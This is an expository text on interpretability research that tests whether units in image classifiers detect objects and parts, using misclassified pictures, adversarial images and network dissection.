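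*Prophecy* also contains a possible counterexample. All four of its rules start with the same unit, whose activation was at or below −2.909 for both groups of cars and above that value for both groups of trucks. On the pictures the rules cover, the unit followed the true label even when CLIP was wrong. However, the two rules for errors cover only 5 cars and 10 trucks in the data used to find them, and they did poorly on new pictures.

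### Units that misfire and units that lose the vote

A network can predict the wrong class even when some of its units respond correctly. Suppose it predicts "van" for a bird whose head is in full view. If the bird-head unit is inactive, it has failed to detect the head. If it is as active as it is for birds that the network recognises, it has detected the head, but units that favour "van" have outweighed it. Averaging a unit's activation over misclassified birds can hide this difference. A mean of half the usual activation could come from a unit that responds at half strength to every misclassified bird, or from one that responds fully to half of them and not at all to the rest. Plotting the individual activations alongside those for recognised birds whose heads are visible would distinguish these cases.

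Hu and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds of failure were for the last layer as a whole. They fitted an equation that translates the ResNet-18's 512 last-layer activations into CLIP's activations for the same picture. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its activations with those for captions such as "An image of a truck", and it can classify the translated activations the same way. If this gives the correct class, the ResNet-18's last layer contained the right information and the fault was in its final weights. Otherwise, the fault was probably in an earlier layer.

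The method requires CLIP to classify the picture itself correctly, which it did for 145 of the 163 errors. The fault appeared to be in the earlier layers for 61 of these and in the final weights for 84. In those 84 cases, more than half of all the errors, the last layer as a whole still seemed to support the true class.

Hu and colleagues tested the method by damaging the network. When they randomised the weights of two units in every convolutional layer, the method correctly traced 4,271 errors to the earlier layers and only 405 to the final weights. When they damaged the final weights instead, it traced 101 errors to the earlier layers and 4,571 to the final weights. But when they damaged only one block of convolutional layers, the method still attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the final weights, which were intact. The 84 errors may therefore include some that began earlier. The result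 also can't show which units were right, because a translation that uses all 512 activations can recover the true class even if many individual units misfired.

The largest body of evidence on single features and natural errors comes from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, whose classifiers use only a few last-layer features for each class. Setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the errors on ImageNet. Annotators judged the predicted class's top feature to be present in about 70% of misclassified pictures, compared with only 17% for a randomly chosen feature. So in most of these errors, the feature had apparently detected a real pattern that the network associates too strongly with one class, as one network did with red tips and maracas. The other 30% may include both false alarms and patterns that the annotators overlooked.

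### Wrong labels, crowded pictures and look-alikes

Wrong labels make an object-level unit look as if it follows the prediction. When the dataset labels a picture of a bird as a van and the network correctly predicts "bird", the tester counts the picture as a van misclassified as a bird. A perfect bird detector is active on it, just like a unit that follows the prediction.

Even a few wrong labels can matter, because most mislabeled pictures end up in the error groups. Suppose that 1% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong and that the network misclassifies 3% of the pictures, independently of the labels. About a quarter of the apparent errors are then pictures that the network classified correctly. If the network misclassifies only 0.5%, the share rises to two thirds. The tester therefore has to check the labels more carefully when the network is more accurate.

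Sarkar and colleagues found many wrongly labelled pictures among the confusions between planes and dogs in CIFAR-10.2, a newer counterpart to CIFAR-10. *ChannelExplorer* describes ImageNet pictures of tigers labelled "tiger cat". Units in the late layers separated these pictures from those of real tiger cats, and so followed the content of the pictures rather than the label. To correct for wrong labels, people should relabel every picture in the two error groups without seeing the original label or the prediction. They should also relabel a sample of the apparently correct pictures, so that they correct labels on both sides of the comparison.

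A picture can also contain both the labeled object and the predicted one. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which tested ImageNet classifiers on generated pictures, describes one in which the network had to choose between "moth" and "daisy". If the label is "moth" and the prediction is "daisy", a good daisy detector will be active and will seem to follow the prediction. Annotators can prevent this by listing every object in the picture, so that L records whether a daisy is present rather than whether the label is "daisy".

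A single class may also include several kinds of object. *ChannelExplorer* found two clusters in a late layer among ImageNet's oxen, one of muskoxen and one of bulls. If a network misclassifies mainly muskoxen, a unit that detects smooth hides will be less active on the errors than on the correctly classified oxen, simply because muskoxen are shaggy. The tester can avoid this by comparing misclassified muskoxen only with correctly classified ones.

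The hardest problem is still that most natural errors are mild. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, compared networks' errors with the class similarities the networks had learned, and found that the two agree more closely in some networks than in others. The four-group test requires two classes that differ in the part the unit supposedly detects. Cars and trucks are unsuitable for testing a wheel detector because both have wheels, so the detector should be active in all four groups. Birds and vans would be suitable, but networks rarely confuse them in ordinary photographs, which is one reason to study errors that researchers induce deliberately.

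## Testing units with adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered by small, computed changes so that a network misclassifies it. For example, an altered photograph of a van can look unchanged to a person while the network confidently predicts "bird". Natural errors are scarce and mostly mild, but an attacker can make a network misclassify almost any picture as almost any class. Adversarial images therefore let a tester measure a supposed bird detector when the picture's content and the network's prediction are unrelated.

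Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", had expected networks to withstand such small changes, because the changes cannot alter what kind of object a picture shows. The test relies on the same idea. If a unit's activation changes while the object stays the same, the unit must have responded to something other than the object, at least on that picture. It is harder to say whether this means the unit never detected the object.

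### One picture, two predictions

An adversarial image can be compared with its original, which has the same label and background and shows the head equally clearly. Any difference in activation can therefore only come from the changed prediction or the barely visible pixel changes. When a network mistakes a bird for a van in an unaltered photo, the bird is often blurred or partly hidden, which could also affect the activation.

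To make such a picture, an attacker chooses a target class and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction most raises that class's probability. Dong and colleagues attacked three networks at once: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network than AlexNet. Starting from a picture x, they looked for an altered picture x* that minimises

λ·d(x, x*) + ℓ₁(x*) + ℓ₂(x*) + ℓ₃(x*).

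Here d is the distance between the two pictures (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). Each ℓ is one network's loss, which is small when that network gives the target class a high probability. The constant λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. Ten to twenty rounds of adjustment were enough.

The researchers altered each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set ten times, once for each of the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest average probability. This produced 500,000 altered pictures. Targeting the least likely classes made mild errors, such as mistaking one species of bird for another, unlikely. The attack almost always worked. VGG-16 classified 68.20% of the original pictures correctly but only 0.32% of the altered ones, and the other two networks did no better on the altered set.

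### The bird-head unit

For each unit, Dong and colleagues collected the 1% of pictures that activated it most (500 ordinary pictures and 5,000 altered ones) and looked at what the pictures in each set had in common.

Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 looked like a bird-head detector on ordinary pictures. The 5,000 altered pictures that activated it most showed various objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. Altered pictures of real birds activated it less. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, each with 500 altered pictures, so birds could easily have filled the top 5,000 if the unit had still been responding to bird heads. Other units in VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-18 behaved similarly.

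However, lists of top pictures give little information about how far a unit's activation fell. An altered bird would drop off the list if the unit's activation went to zero, but it might also drop off if the unit kept 80% of its original activation and enough misclassified vans activated it more strongly. Dong and colleagues write that the unit does not fire for altered birds, but they give no activations that would distinguish the two cases.

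The experiment also lacks comparisons with altered birds that the network still classifies as birds and altered vans that it still classifies as vans. Without them, it is hard to separate the effect of the new prediction from the effect of changing the pixels. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial change would be a reasonable control.

### Scoring content against prediction

To go beyond inspection, Dong and colleagues scored each unit by how strongly its top ordinary pictures concentrate on a few related classes. Let pᵢ be the share of those pictures with label i. The similarity between classes i and j is

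c(i,j) = exp(−d(i,j)²/2),

where d(i,j) is the number of steps between them in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of meanings. The level-and-consistency score, LC, is the sum of pᵢ·pⱼ·c(i,j) over all pairs of classes, including each class paired with itself.

A unit whose top pictures all have one label gets a score of 1. Two classes that share a parent in the tree are two steps apart, which gives them a similarity of 0.14. A unit that responds equally to ten such classes therefore gets 0.22, compared with 0.10 for ten unrelated classes. Five volunteers each looked at the top pictures for 2,000 pairs of units and chose the unit that more consistently represented a high-level concept. They agreed with the score on 84% to 89% of the pairs.

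Two further measures compare a unit's top ordinary pictures with its top altered pictures. CS1 measures how similar the classes are when the altered pictures keep their original labels, so it is high if the unit responds to content. CS2 uses the target classes instead, so it is high if the unit follows the prediction. Writing ⟨p, q⟩ for the sum of pᵢ·qⱼ·c(i,j) over all pairs,

CS1 = ⟨p, q⟩ / √(⟨p, p⟩·⟨q, q⟩),

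where q contains the original classes of the altered pictures. CS2 is the same with the target classes in place of q.

Suppose there are only three classes, so unrelated that the similarity between any two is zero, and a unit's top pictures divide as follows.

| Class | Ordinary pictures, by label | Altered pictures, by original class | Altered pictures, by target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
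| Plane | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

For CS1, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.12 and the denominator is √(0.68 × 0.54) = 0.61, so CS1 is about 0.20. For CS2, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the denominator is √(0.68 × 0.82) = 0.75, so CS2 is about 0.99. Most of the altered pictures show teapots, but the unit responds to them because the network classifies them as birds.

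Dong and colleagues averaged both measures over units with similar LC scores. As the LC score rose, CS1 fell and CS2 rose in all three networks. So for the units that looked most like object or part detectors, the altered pictures matched by predicted class and not by content.

There are two reasons to be careful with this trend. First, the LC score measures class selectivity, not part-level meaning. A perfect wheel detector that responds to cars, bicycles and planes would get a low score, so the test provides little evidence about parts that many classes share. Second, the units came from every convolutional layer. Highly class-selective units are more common in late layers, where activations are more closely related to the prediction regardless of selectivity, so depth may explain some of the trend. Comparing units with high and low scores within one layer would be better.

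CS1 and CS2 can both be high, although Dong and colleagues say they cannot. If a unit responds equally to cats and dogs, and its top altered pictures are half cats misclassified as dogs and half dogs misclassified as cats, both measures equal 1. Such swaps should be rare in their tests because they chose very unlikely targets, but they could occur if a tester attacks pairs of similar classes.

### How far the whole layer moves

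The last convolutional layer as a whole shifted in the same direction. For each altered picture, Dong and colleagues measured the average distance between its activations and those of ordinary pictures of its original class, then divided it by the average distance among those ordinary pictures. A ratio of 1 would mean that the altered picture was as close to its original class as a typical member. The ratio averaged 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18. They also divided the altered picture's distance from the target class by the average distance between the two classes. This ratio averaged 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76 for the same networks, so the altered pictures had moved towards their targets.

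The ratios have different denominators, so they do not show which class an altered picture is closer to. If the average distance between pictures within the original class is taken as 1, VGG-16's first ratio corresponds to a distance of 1.26 from the original class. If the two classes are on average 1.5 apart, its second ratio corresponds to a distance of 1.5 × 0.73 = 1.10 from the target class, so the target is closer. If they are 2 apart, the distance to the target is 1.46 and the original class is closer.

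Altered pictures also produce different activations from ordinary members of the predicted class. Dong and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class's activations on the training pictures, then measured how probable each new picture's activations were under the distribution for its predicted class. A randomly chosen altered picture would look less probable than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 82% of the time for AlexNet, 85% for VGG-16 and 93% for ResNet-18. A unit that behaves oddly on altered pictures is therefore doing so on inputs that are unusual for the whole layer.

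### Attacks on the units that matter to a class

Bau and colleagues observed much the same pattern as Dong and colleagues but described it in nearly opposite terms. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so that a scene classifier predicted "bedroom", and measured the four units most important to each class (the ones whose removal most harms recognition of it). The attack lowered the activations of units that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units that detect beds, people's heads and sofas in parts of the picture that contained none of these. Across 1,000 altered pictures with various targets, the units that changed most were the few that mattered most to the original and target classes. Bau and colleagues still call these units detectors and say the attack fooled them.

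In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) ranked the units in four layers of a ResNet-152 by how much an attack changed the area where each unit was strongly active. The most disturbed units matched labelled concepts better than random groups of the same size, and the link was stronger in the two deeper layers. A tester who picks units because they have clear names is therefore likely to pick units that attacks disturb a lot.

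When a picture of an airliner was altered so that the network predicted "seashore", the airplane unit in a late layer became less active and a beach unit became more active. A unit in an early layer that responds to blue kept responding, perhaps because the sky and the sea are both blue, so changing its response would have done little to change the prediction. However, when another attack made the network predict "studio couch" for a picture of a table lamp, a unit that responds to orange became less active. How a unit responds to an attack may therefore depend as much on which classes the attacker chose as on what the unit detects.

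The results for wheel units are more complicated. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the 8,200 CIFAR-10 test pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, and every attack succeeded. In the network's last convolutional layer, unit 476 responded to the wheels and tails of planes, and unit 214 responded to the wheels of cars. When an attack changed the prediction from "plane" to "car", unit 476 became inactive and unit 214 became active at the plane's wheels. When an attack changed "car" to "plane", the reverse happened.

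Neither unit is a general wheel detector, since each does not respond to the other class's wheels in ordinary pictures. But if unit 214 merely followed the prediction "car", there would be no reason for it to be active at the wheels. The prediction seems to determine whether the unit responds, and the picture's content where. "Car wheel" may therefore be a fair name for what it detects in ordinary pictures. The evidence is limited to a few displayed examples. Li and colleagues also chose the two units whose contributions to the class scores differed most between planes and cars, which guaranteed a large shift.

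Another of their units, unit 403, contributed almost as much after an attack changed the prediction from "cat" to "dog", but its active region moved from the cat's face to its feet. When an attack changed "dog" to "cat", the region moved from the feet to the face. A tester who recorded only the unit's average activation for each picture would miss these shifts.

An attack can also work by amplifying the network's response to something that is in the picture. When an attack made a scene classifier label a boxing ring "martial arts gym", Li and colleagues found that a unit responding to the ropes became less active and a unit responding to the people in the ring became more active. The people unit supports the wrong class, but it is responding to something in the picture, unlike the bed units that became active on the ski slope.

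### Can a fooled unit still be a detector?

Dong and colleagues concluded in 2017 that units do not truly detect objects or parts, but the attack itself selects for the pattern they found. For the prediction to change from "van" to "bird", some last-layer units that favour "bird" must become more active, or some that favour "van" less active. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the total squared change in activations, shifts each unit in proportion to the difference between its weights for the two classes. Real attacks minimise changes to pixels instead, but they should also tend to shift the units with the most influence on the prediction.

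In the cat and dog network with three perfect part detectors, for example, the ear detector fires on 14% of the dogs that the network recognises, the ones with pointed ears. To make the network predict "cat" for a dog it recognises, an attacker has to get at least two detectors to fire. Suppose the attacker can fool any detector, fools as few as possible, and picks among them at random. Exactly two detectors then fire on each altered dog, and the ear detector's rate rises to 67%. On cats altered so that the network predicts "dog", only one detector still fires, and the ear detector's rate falls from 86% to 33%.

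The ear detector is never wrong on ordinary pictures, but adversarial images make it fire on dogs without pointed ears and fail to fire on cats whose ears are fully visible. Unit 147 could likewise detect bird heads very well in ordinary photographs and still behave as Dong and colleagues observed. Their experiment shows that the unit can be made to respond without a bird head, but not how often it does so on ordinary photographs.

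One reply is that a real detector should withstand changes nobody can see. The head is still in the picture, so a unit that responds to heads should respond to it. On a strict reading of "detects bird heads", unit 147 fails, because its response depends on something other than the head. The reply is strongest when people use the unit's name to explain a decision about a picture that an attacker may have altered, since they will then take the unit's activity as evidence of a head that isn't there.

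As a general standard, though, this test may also rule out detectors in brains. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) examines a brain area that primates use to recognise objects, and reports that small, computed changes to a picture could completely alter which category a recorded neuron preferred. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt the traditional classification of such neurons by the categories they respond to. One could equally conclude that the classification holds for ordinary pictures and needs separate evidence for others.

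Dong and colleagues moved towards that position in a short 2019 paper with the same title. They accept that a unit may detect a meaningful concept in real pictures, but call it "ambiguous" if altered pictures without the concept also activate it. They define a unit's consistency with a concept as the probability that a picture contains the concept, given that it activates the unit. This probability depends on the set of pictures used. The same unit can have a high value for ordinary photographs and a low one for adversarial images, so a report on a unit should give both. The 2019 claim is more defensible than the 2017 one.

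A tester can also add a penalty to the attack for changing the unit's activation and see whether the attack still succeeds. If the attack can make the network predict "van" for a bird while the bird-head unit stays at its usual level, the unit does not have to follow the prediction, and lowering its activation in the ordinary attack was only one of several possible ways to change the prediction. If the attack fails, or needs much larger pixel changes, the unit and the class are closely linked.

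Researchers could also design the attack on different networks from the ones they test. Dong and colleagues tested the same three networks they had attacked, so the search for altered pictures could exploit those networks' own units. Altered pictures often fool networks that were not used to make them. An attack designed on another network would not be tuned to the unit under test, although it must still change some influential units if it changes the prediction.

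### Training a network to resist

In adversarial training, a network learns from altered pictures as well as ordinary ones, with the correct label for both. Dong and colleagues retrained their three networks to minimise

0.5·ℓ(x) + 0.5·ℓ(x*) + 0.1·‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖²,

where ℓ is now the loss for the correct class and φ is the last convolutional layer's activations. The third term penalises any difference between a picture's activations before and after the alteration.

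Afterwards the pattern reversed. CS1 stayed high and CS2 low, even for units with high LC scores, and the top altered pictures now resembled the top ordinary ones. In all three networks, the distance from the original class fell to 0.98 or 0.99 of normal, and the distance from the target class rose to between 0.87 and 0.92, so some shift towards the target remained. The networks also became less accurate on ordinary pictures.

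| Network | Ordinary pictures, before | Ordinary pictures, after | Altered pictures, before | Altered pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.53% | 49.89% | 0.32% | 41.37% |
| VGG-16 | 68.20% | 62.81% | 0.32% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.38% | 64.24% | 0.02% | 46.42% |

These figures count a prediction as correct only if the right class has the highest score. The drop of 1% to 4% that Dong and colleagues mention in their main text is in how often the right class is among the top five.

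The last column weakens the conclusion that the retrained units respond to content. The retrained networks classified more than 40% of the altered pictures correctly, so for those pictures the predicted class was again the original class. A unit that only followed the prediction would also have produced a higher CS1 and a lower CS2. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester has to attack the retrained network again and keep only the pictures that fool it. Many pictures would qualify, because a simple one-step attack that changed each pixel value by up to 5 out of 255 cut the retrained networks' accuracy to between 4% and 10%. Dong and colleagues do not report how the units responded to those pictures.

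The 2019 paper comes closer to such a test, because it generated new altered pictures for each network, including the retrained ones. It used pictures with every object outlined and counted the units whose active regions matched labelled objects. In the original VGG-16, the share of matching units was 34.6% on ordinary pictures and 6.4% on altered ones. After retraining, the shares were 30.9% and 17.4%, so the drop was smaller but still large. Retraining hardly helped ResNet-18, where the share on altered pictures rose only from 6.1% to 6.8%, and the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 66.30% to 54.01%.

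The share of units that matched textures also fell, from 11.9% to 2.9% in the original VGG-16, when the pictures were altered. Textures are not tied to single classes the way birds are, so the attack apparently disturbed many units besides those that follow a particular prediction. After retraining, the texture units recovered more fully than the object units, and their share on altered pictures was 14.1%.

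Retraining changes the filters, so unit 147 may detect something different afterwards. Even a complete reversal in the retrained network could not show what the original unit 147 detected.

### Evidence from newer networks

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the 2017 experiment on a vision transformer, with each unit's altered pictures sorted by content and by predicted class. Recent work addresses related questions, often using sparse autoencoder features instead of units.

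Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose how an attack could fool a good detector. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions overlap and activating one slightly activates others. The overlap does little harm on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can raise many features a little. If 100 features each rise by 0.1 and each overlaps with the bird-head direction by 0.1, the apparent bird-head activation rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, even though there is no bird head and no single feature has changed much.

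Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks, where they could measure superposition exactly. More superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced it. In a ResNet-18, they counted active features on 100,000 ordinary and 100,000 altered pictures. A strong, repeated attack raised the average number in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under the strong attack fits the proposal that such attacks activate many features at once. It is also further evidence that altered pictures produce different activity inside the network from ordinary pictures of the predicted class. But Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in the ResNet-18, so they cannot say how much of the effect it explains there. The count also doesn't show whether the extra features belong to the target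 class.

For vision transformers, *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares which units matter most on adversarial and ordinary images. Few units in the first three layers were important only on adversarial images. The share reached 30% to 40% in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last one or two layers. The researchers attribute the drop to the final layers' focus on class-specific features. This would fit with adversarial images activating the same late units as ordinary images of the target class, but the comparison does not identify what any of these units detect.

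*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a layer-by-layer comparison of sparse autoencoder features on original, adversarial and randomly noisy images. It compares how many features are active, how strongly they activate, and how much the sets of active features overlap. The noisy images are the control that the 2017 experiment lacked. The researchers present the comparison as exploratory.

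*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "adversarial" for pictures with ordinary blur or noise, not changes computed to fool the network, so it does not repeat the retraining experiment. Training on heavily blurred pictures raised a transformer's accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, but the similarity between the features active on a picture and on its blurred copy hardly changed. Better accuracy after retraining is therefore not evidence that the units have become better detectors.

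## Matching active regions to labelled objects and parts

Most published names for units are based on unaltered pictures. If someone has marked the dogs and their heads in a picture, a tester can measure whether a unit's active region fits the dogs or the heads better. This compares the unit with the picture's content instead of its class label, and can help distinguish object-level units from part-level ones. The comparison doesn't include the network's prediction, so the tester has to consider that separately.

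### Naming a unit from its strongest pictures

The first large attempts relied on human raters. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues asked raters to name the common theme of the pictures that activated each unit most strongly, mark any pictures that did not fit, and classify the theme, from simple colours and lines to object parts, whole objects and scenes. To catch careless raters, they mixed in three pictures with strongly negative scores, which raters had to reject before they could submit. A unit's precision was the share of its pictures that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the researchers analysed the themes of only these units.

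The study compared two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on 205 kinds of scene. The ImageNet network had more units that detected parts, most of them around the fourth convolutional layer. In its last pooling layer, 15 of the 256 units detected dogs, and units tended to detect objects that were among the network's own classes. For such units, a rater cannot tell an object detector from a unit that follows the predicted class. The scene network had more units that detected objects, including nine for people and six for different types of lamp, although its classes are places such as bedrooms and coasts.

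Naming a unit after the pictures that activate it most strongly can overstate how well it detects an object or part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed annotators the ten pictures per object class that most strongly activated each filter of their AlexNet, and the annotators found filters for 59 of 105 labelled parts. The researchers also tested how well the filters located the parts in every picture of the class, penalizing false detections. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed this test, even though several filters could be combined to detect one part.

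### Network dissection, step by step

Network dissection replaces the raters with marked pictures. Bau and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2020 study as follows.

1. Mark every pixel of every test picture with the concepts it belongs to. A pixel on a dog's head counts as both "dog" and "head".
2. Run the pictures through the network and find the value that the unit exceeds at 1% of all positions in all pictures. This is the unit's threshold.
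3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the picture, filling in values between the original ones, and count every pixel above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and marked by the number that are active, marked or both. The result is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 100% for a perfect match and 0% if the two regions never meet. The counts are totals over the whole set of pictures.
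5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and discard the name if that IoU is below 4%.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels of a picture. Of these, 400 fall on a dog that covers 5,000 pixels, and 350 of them fall on its head, which covers 600. For the dog, the union is 1,000 + 5,000 − 400 = 5,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/5,600, or 7%. For the head, the union is 1,000 + 600 − 350 = 1,250 pixels, so the IoU is 350/1,250, or 28%. Both IoUs pass the 4% cut-off, but the head's is higher, so dissection would label the unit "head", even though 600 of the 1,000 active pixels are not on the dog.

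A unit can match "head" better than "dog" even if it doesn't need a head to respond. Suppose there is a second picture in which the dog's head is behind a fence, and the unit is just as active, again with 400 of its 1,000 active pixels on the dog, which covers 5,000 pixels. Over both pictures, the match is still 7% for the dog (800/11,200) and is 16% for the head (350/2,250), so the unit is still named "head". The dog becomes the better match only when there are at least four pictures with a hidden head for every one with a visible head. A unit that responds to dogs from any side, but whose active region usually sits near the face, will therefore get a part's name in most collections of photographs. To detect this, the tester has to look separately at the pictures in which the head is hidden.

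### What the cut-offs do

A cut-off of 4% sounds very low, but the highest possible IoU is often low too. The threshold makes 1% of all positions active whatever the unit detects. If dogs cover 10% of all pixels, even a unit that is active only on dogs cannot score above 10%. By contrast, a unit that was active at random would score about 1% for dogs, so 4% is well above chance for a single concept. (Picking the best of many concepts raises the chance score somewhat.)

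By the same arithmetic, a concept that covers less than 0.04% or more than 25% of all pixels cannot reach the 4% threshold. If a bird's head fills 0.8% of a picture and appears in fewer than one picture in twenty, it covers less than 0.04% of all pixels, so even a perfect detector of bird heads would fail. Before reporting that a layer has no unit for a part, a tester should check whether the part could have passed.

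The original 2017 version of the method, by Bau and colleagues, set the threshold at the top 0.5% of positions. Its 1,197 concepts came from several datasets, and only some pictures had labelled parts, so it scored each concept only on pictures with at least one label from the same category, such as objects or parts. A unit's scores for "dog" and "head" could therefore come from different pictures, which makes a small difference between them harder to interpret.

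Bau and colleagues checked the names with human raters. In the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the names from dissection and 91% of the names that other people had written. These figures exclude about a quarter of the units, for which raters had not agreed with the human-written name. The dissection and human-written names sometimes differ in whether they refer to a whole object or a part. For example, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, dissection named one unit "cat" where a person had written "animal faces".

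A unit with a high IoU can also get a label that is too narrow. Unit 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, matched airplanes with an IoU of 14.4%, but the images that activated it most strongly included white ellipsoids as well as jets.

A unit can match a labelled part well and yet depend on the network's prediction. A dog-head unit that becomes active only when the network predicts "dog" can still be active in the right place, like the car-wheel unit that Li and colleagues studied under attack. A tester can fix one threshold for the unit and compute the IoU separately for dogs the network recognises and dogs it misclassifies. If the two values are similar, and the heads are equally visible in both groups, the match does not depend on the prediction.

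### How many units match parts

In 2020, Bau and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched only 28 object classes but 25 parts, the most of any layer. Each concept is counted once per layer, even if several units match it.

Two details of the method affect how to interpret the part count. The marks came from a segmentation network, a program that assigns every pixel to a concept. Its average IoU against human marks was only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so some matches may reflect errors that the two networks share. The list of parts also included the top, bottom, left and right half of every object. With 335 objects, these halves would make up about 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. The top half of a bed, for example, is a region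 that a unit can match, but it isn't a part in the ordinary sense.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used a stricter test. They treated every local peak in a filter's map as a detection and trained a regression to turn it into a box around the part. A detection counted as correct only if its box had an IoU of at least 40% with the part's true box. They scored each filter by its average precision, which is high only if the filter finds most instances of the part with few false detections. A part passed if the best combination of filters in the last convolutional layer reached an average precision of 30 out of 100.

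The 34 parts that passed were mostly large, such as torsos, or important for recognising the object, such as wheels. Average precision correlated with part size at 0.7. A single filter reached an average precision of 58 for people's heads, while the best combination of filters for horses' ears reached only about 7. For 71 parts, some combination found more than half of the instances, but often with many false detections.

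Even these results came from a favourable test. The researchers showed the network only the inside of boxes around objects of the right class, taken from pictures it had trained on. The test can therefore show that a filter finds the head on a cow, but not that it stays inactive on a van. The results also depended heavily on the box regression, without which the average for the best single filters fell from 19.0 to 6.1.

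Even the filters with the most influence on a class often respond to discriminative patches that don't match a single, whole part. Some of those for bicycles responded to a fragment of the wheel, such as its bottom edge, and one for birds covered the wing together with the tail. Network dissection would probably label the wheel-fragment filters "wheel", since a region that covers the bottom third of every wheel and nothing else has an IoU of 33% with wheels.

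One filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may detect something more general that people have no word for. Dissection would give it a single name. If the filter were active on 300 pixels of each part, and each part covered 1,000 pixels, its IoU with "wheel" would be 300/(900 + 1,000 − 300), or 19%, although two thirds of its active pixels were on animals. The filter plainly doesn't follow one predicted class either.

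A part that no single unit matches may still be present in the layer, so a failed match doesn't show that the network can't recognise the part. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) clustered similar patterns of activation across all units at each position of a VGG-16. By their rough estimate, about 70% of the clusters had patches that looked alike, compared with about 30% of single filters. They also tested how well filters and clusters could find labelled points on cars. The best single filters averaged 0.38 out of 1, the best clusters 0.45, and a classifier trained on the labelled points 0.58.

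### An airplane unit in a network with no airplane class

Object detection is easier to distinguish from class prediction when the network has no class for the object. In 2020, Bau and colleagues dissected a scene network with five aviation classes: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Pictures in these classes do not always contain airplanes, and no training label mentions airplanes. Yet unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%.

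Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on photographs from ImageNet, which the network had never seen. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, airliners and warplanes, show airplanes. The researchers classified a photograph as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of airplane photographs classified correctly and the percentage of other photographs classified correctly.

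The network has no "airplane" output for unit 150 to follow, but it predicts a scene for every photograph, and it may well predict "airfield" for an airliner on the tarmac. Suppose it predicts one of the five aviation scenes for 80% of the airplane photographs and 5% of the others. A unit that was active exactly when the network made one of these predictions would have a balanced accuracy of (80 + 95)/2 = 87.5%, slightly better than unit 150. Accuracy alone therefore cannot rule out that unit 150 follows the aviation scene predictions. Its overlap with airplanes makes this less likely, because a unit that followed those predictions could equally well be active on the runway or the sky, but, as with the car-wheel unit, the overlap does not rule it out.

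A tester can check this by holding the predicted scene fixed. The tester runs the ImageNet photographs through the scene network, keeps those it predicts as "airfield", and compares unit 150's activity on the ones with and without an airplane. If the unit is clearly more active on the ones with an airplane, the predicted scene cannot be the reason, because it is the same for both groups. The tester should then hold the object fixed and compare airplane photographs predicted as "airfield" with airplane photographs predicted as another scene, such as a seaplane photograph predicted as "beach". An airplane detector should be active on both.

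Several details matter in practice:

- Few photographs will share any one predicted scene, so it helps to pool them all in a regression with a separate constant for each scene, plus a term for whether an airplane is present.
- Two photographs can both get the prediction "airfield" when the network gives it a probability of 30% for one and 99% for the other. Adding the total probability of the five aviation scenes to the regression reduces this difference.
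- The tester can use ImageNet's training photographs as well as its validation set, because this network trained on neither. That provides roughly 2,500 airplanes instead of 100.
- People need to check for airplanes in the other classes. ImageNet has a class for aircraft carriers, for instance, and many of those have jets on deck.

Comparing only pictures with the same prediction also selects pictures on which the unit is wrong, so a good detector looks worse than it is. This happened with the imperfect ear detector, where the gap between cats with visible ears and dogs without pointed ears shrinks from 80 points to 43 among pictures with the prediction "cat". If a gap remains for unit 150, that would be good evidence that it responds to airplanes, but a small or missing gap would be weaker evidence that it doesn't.

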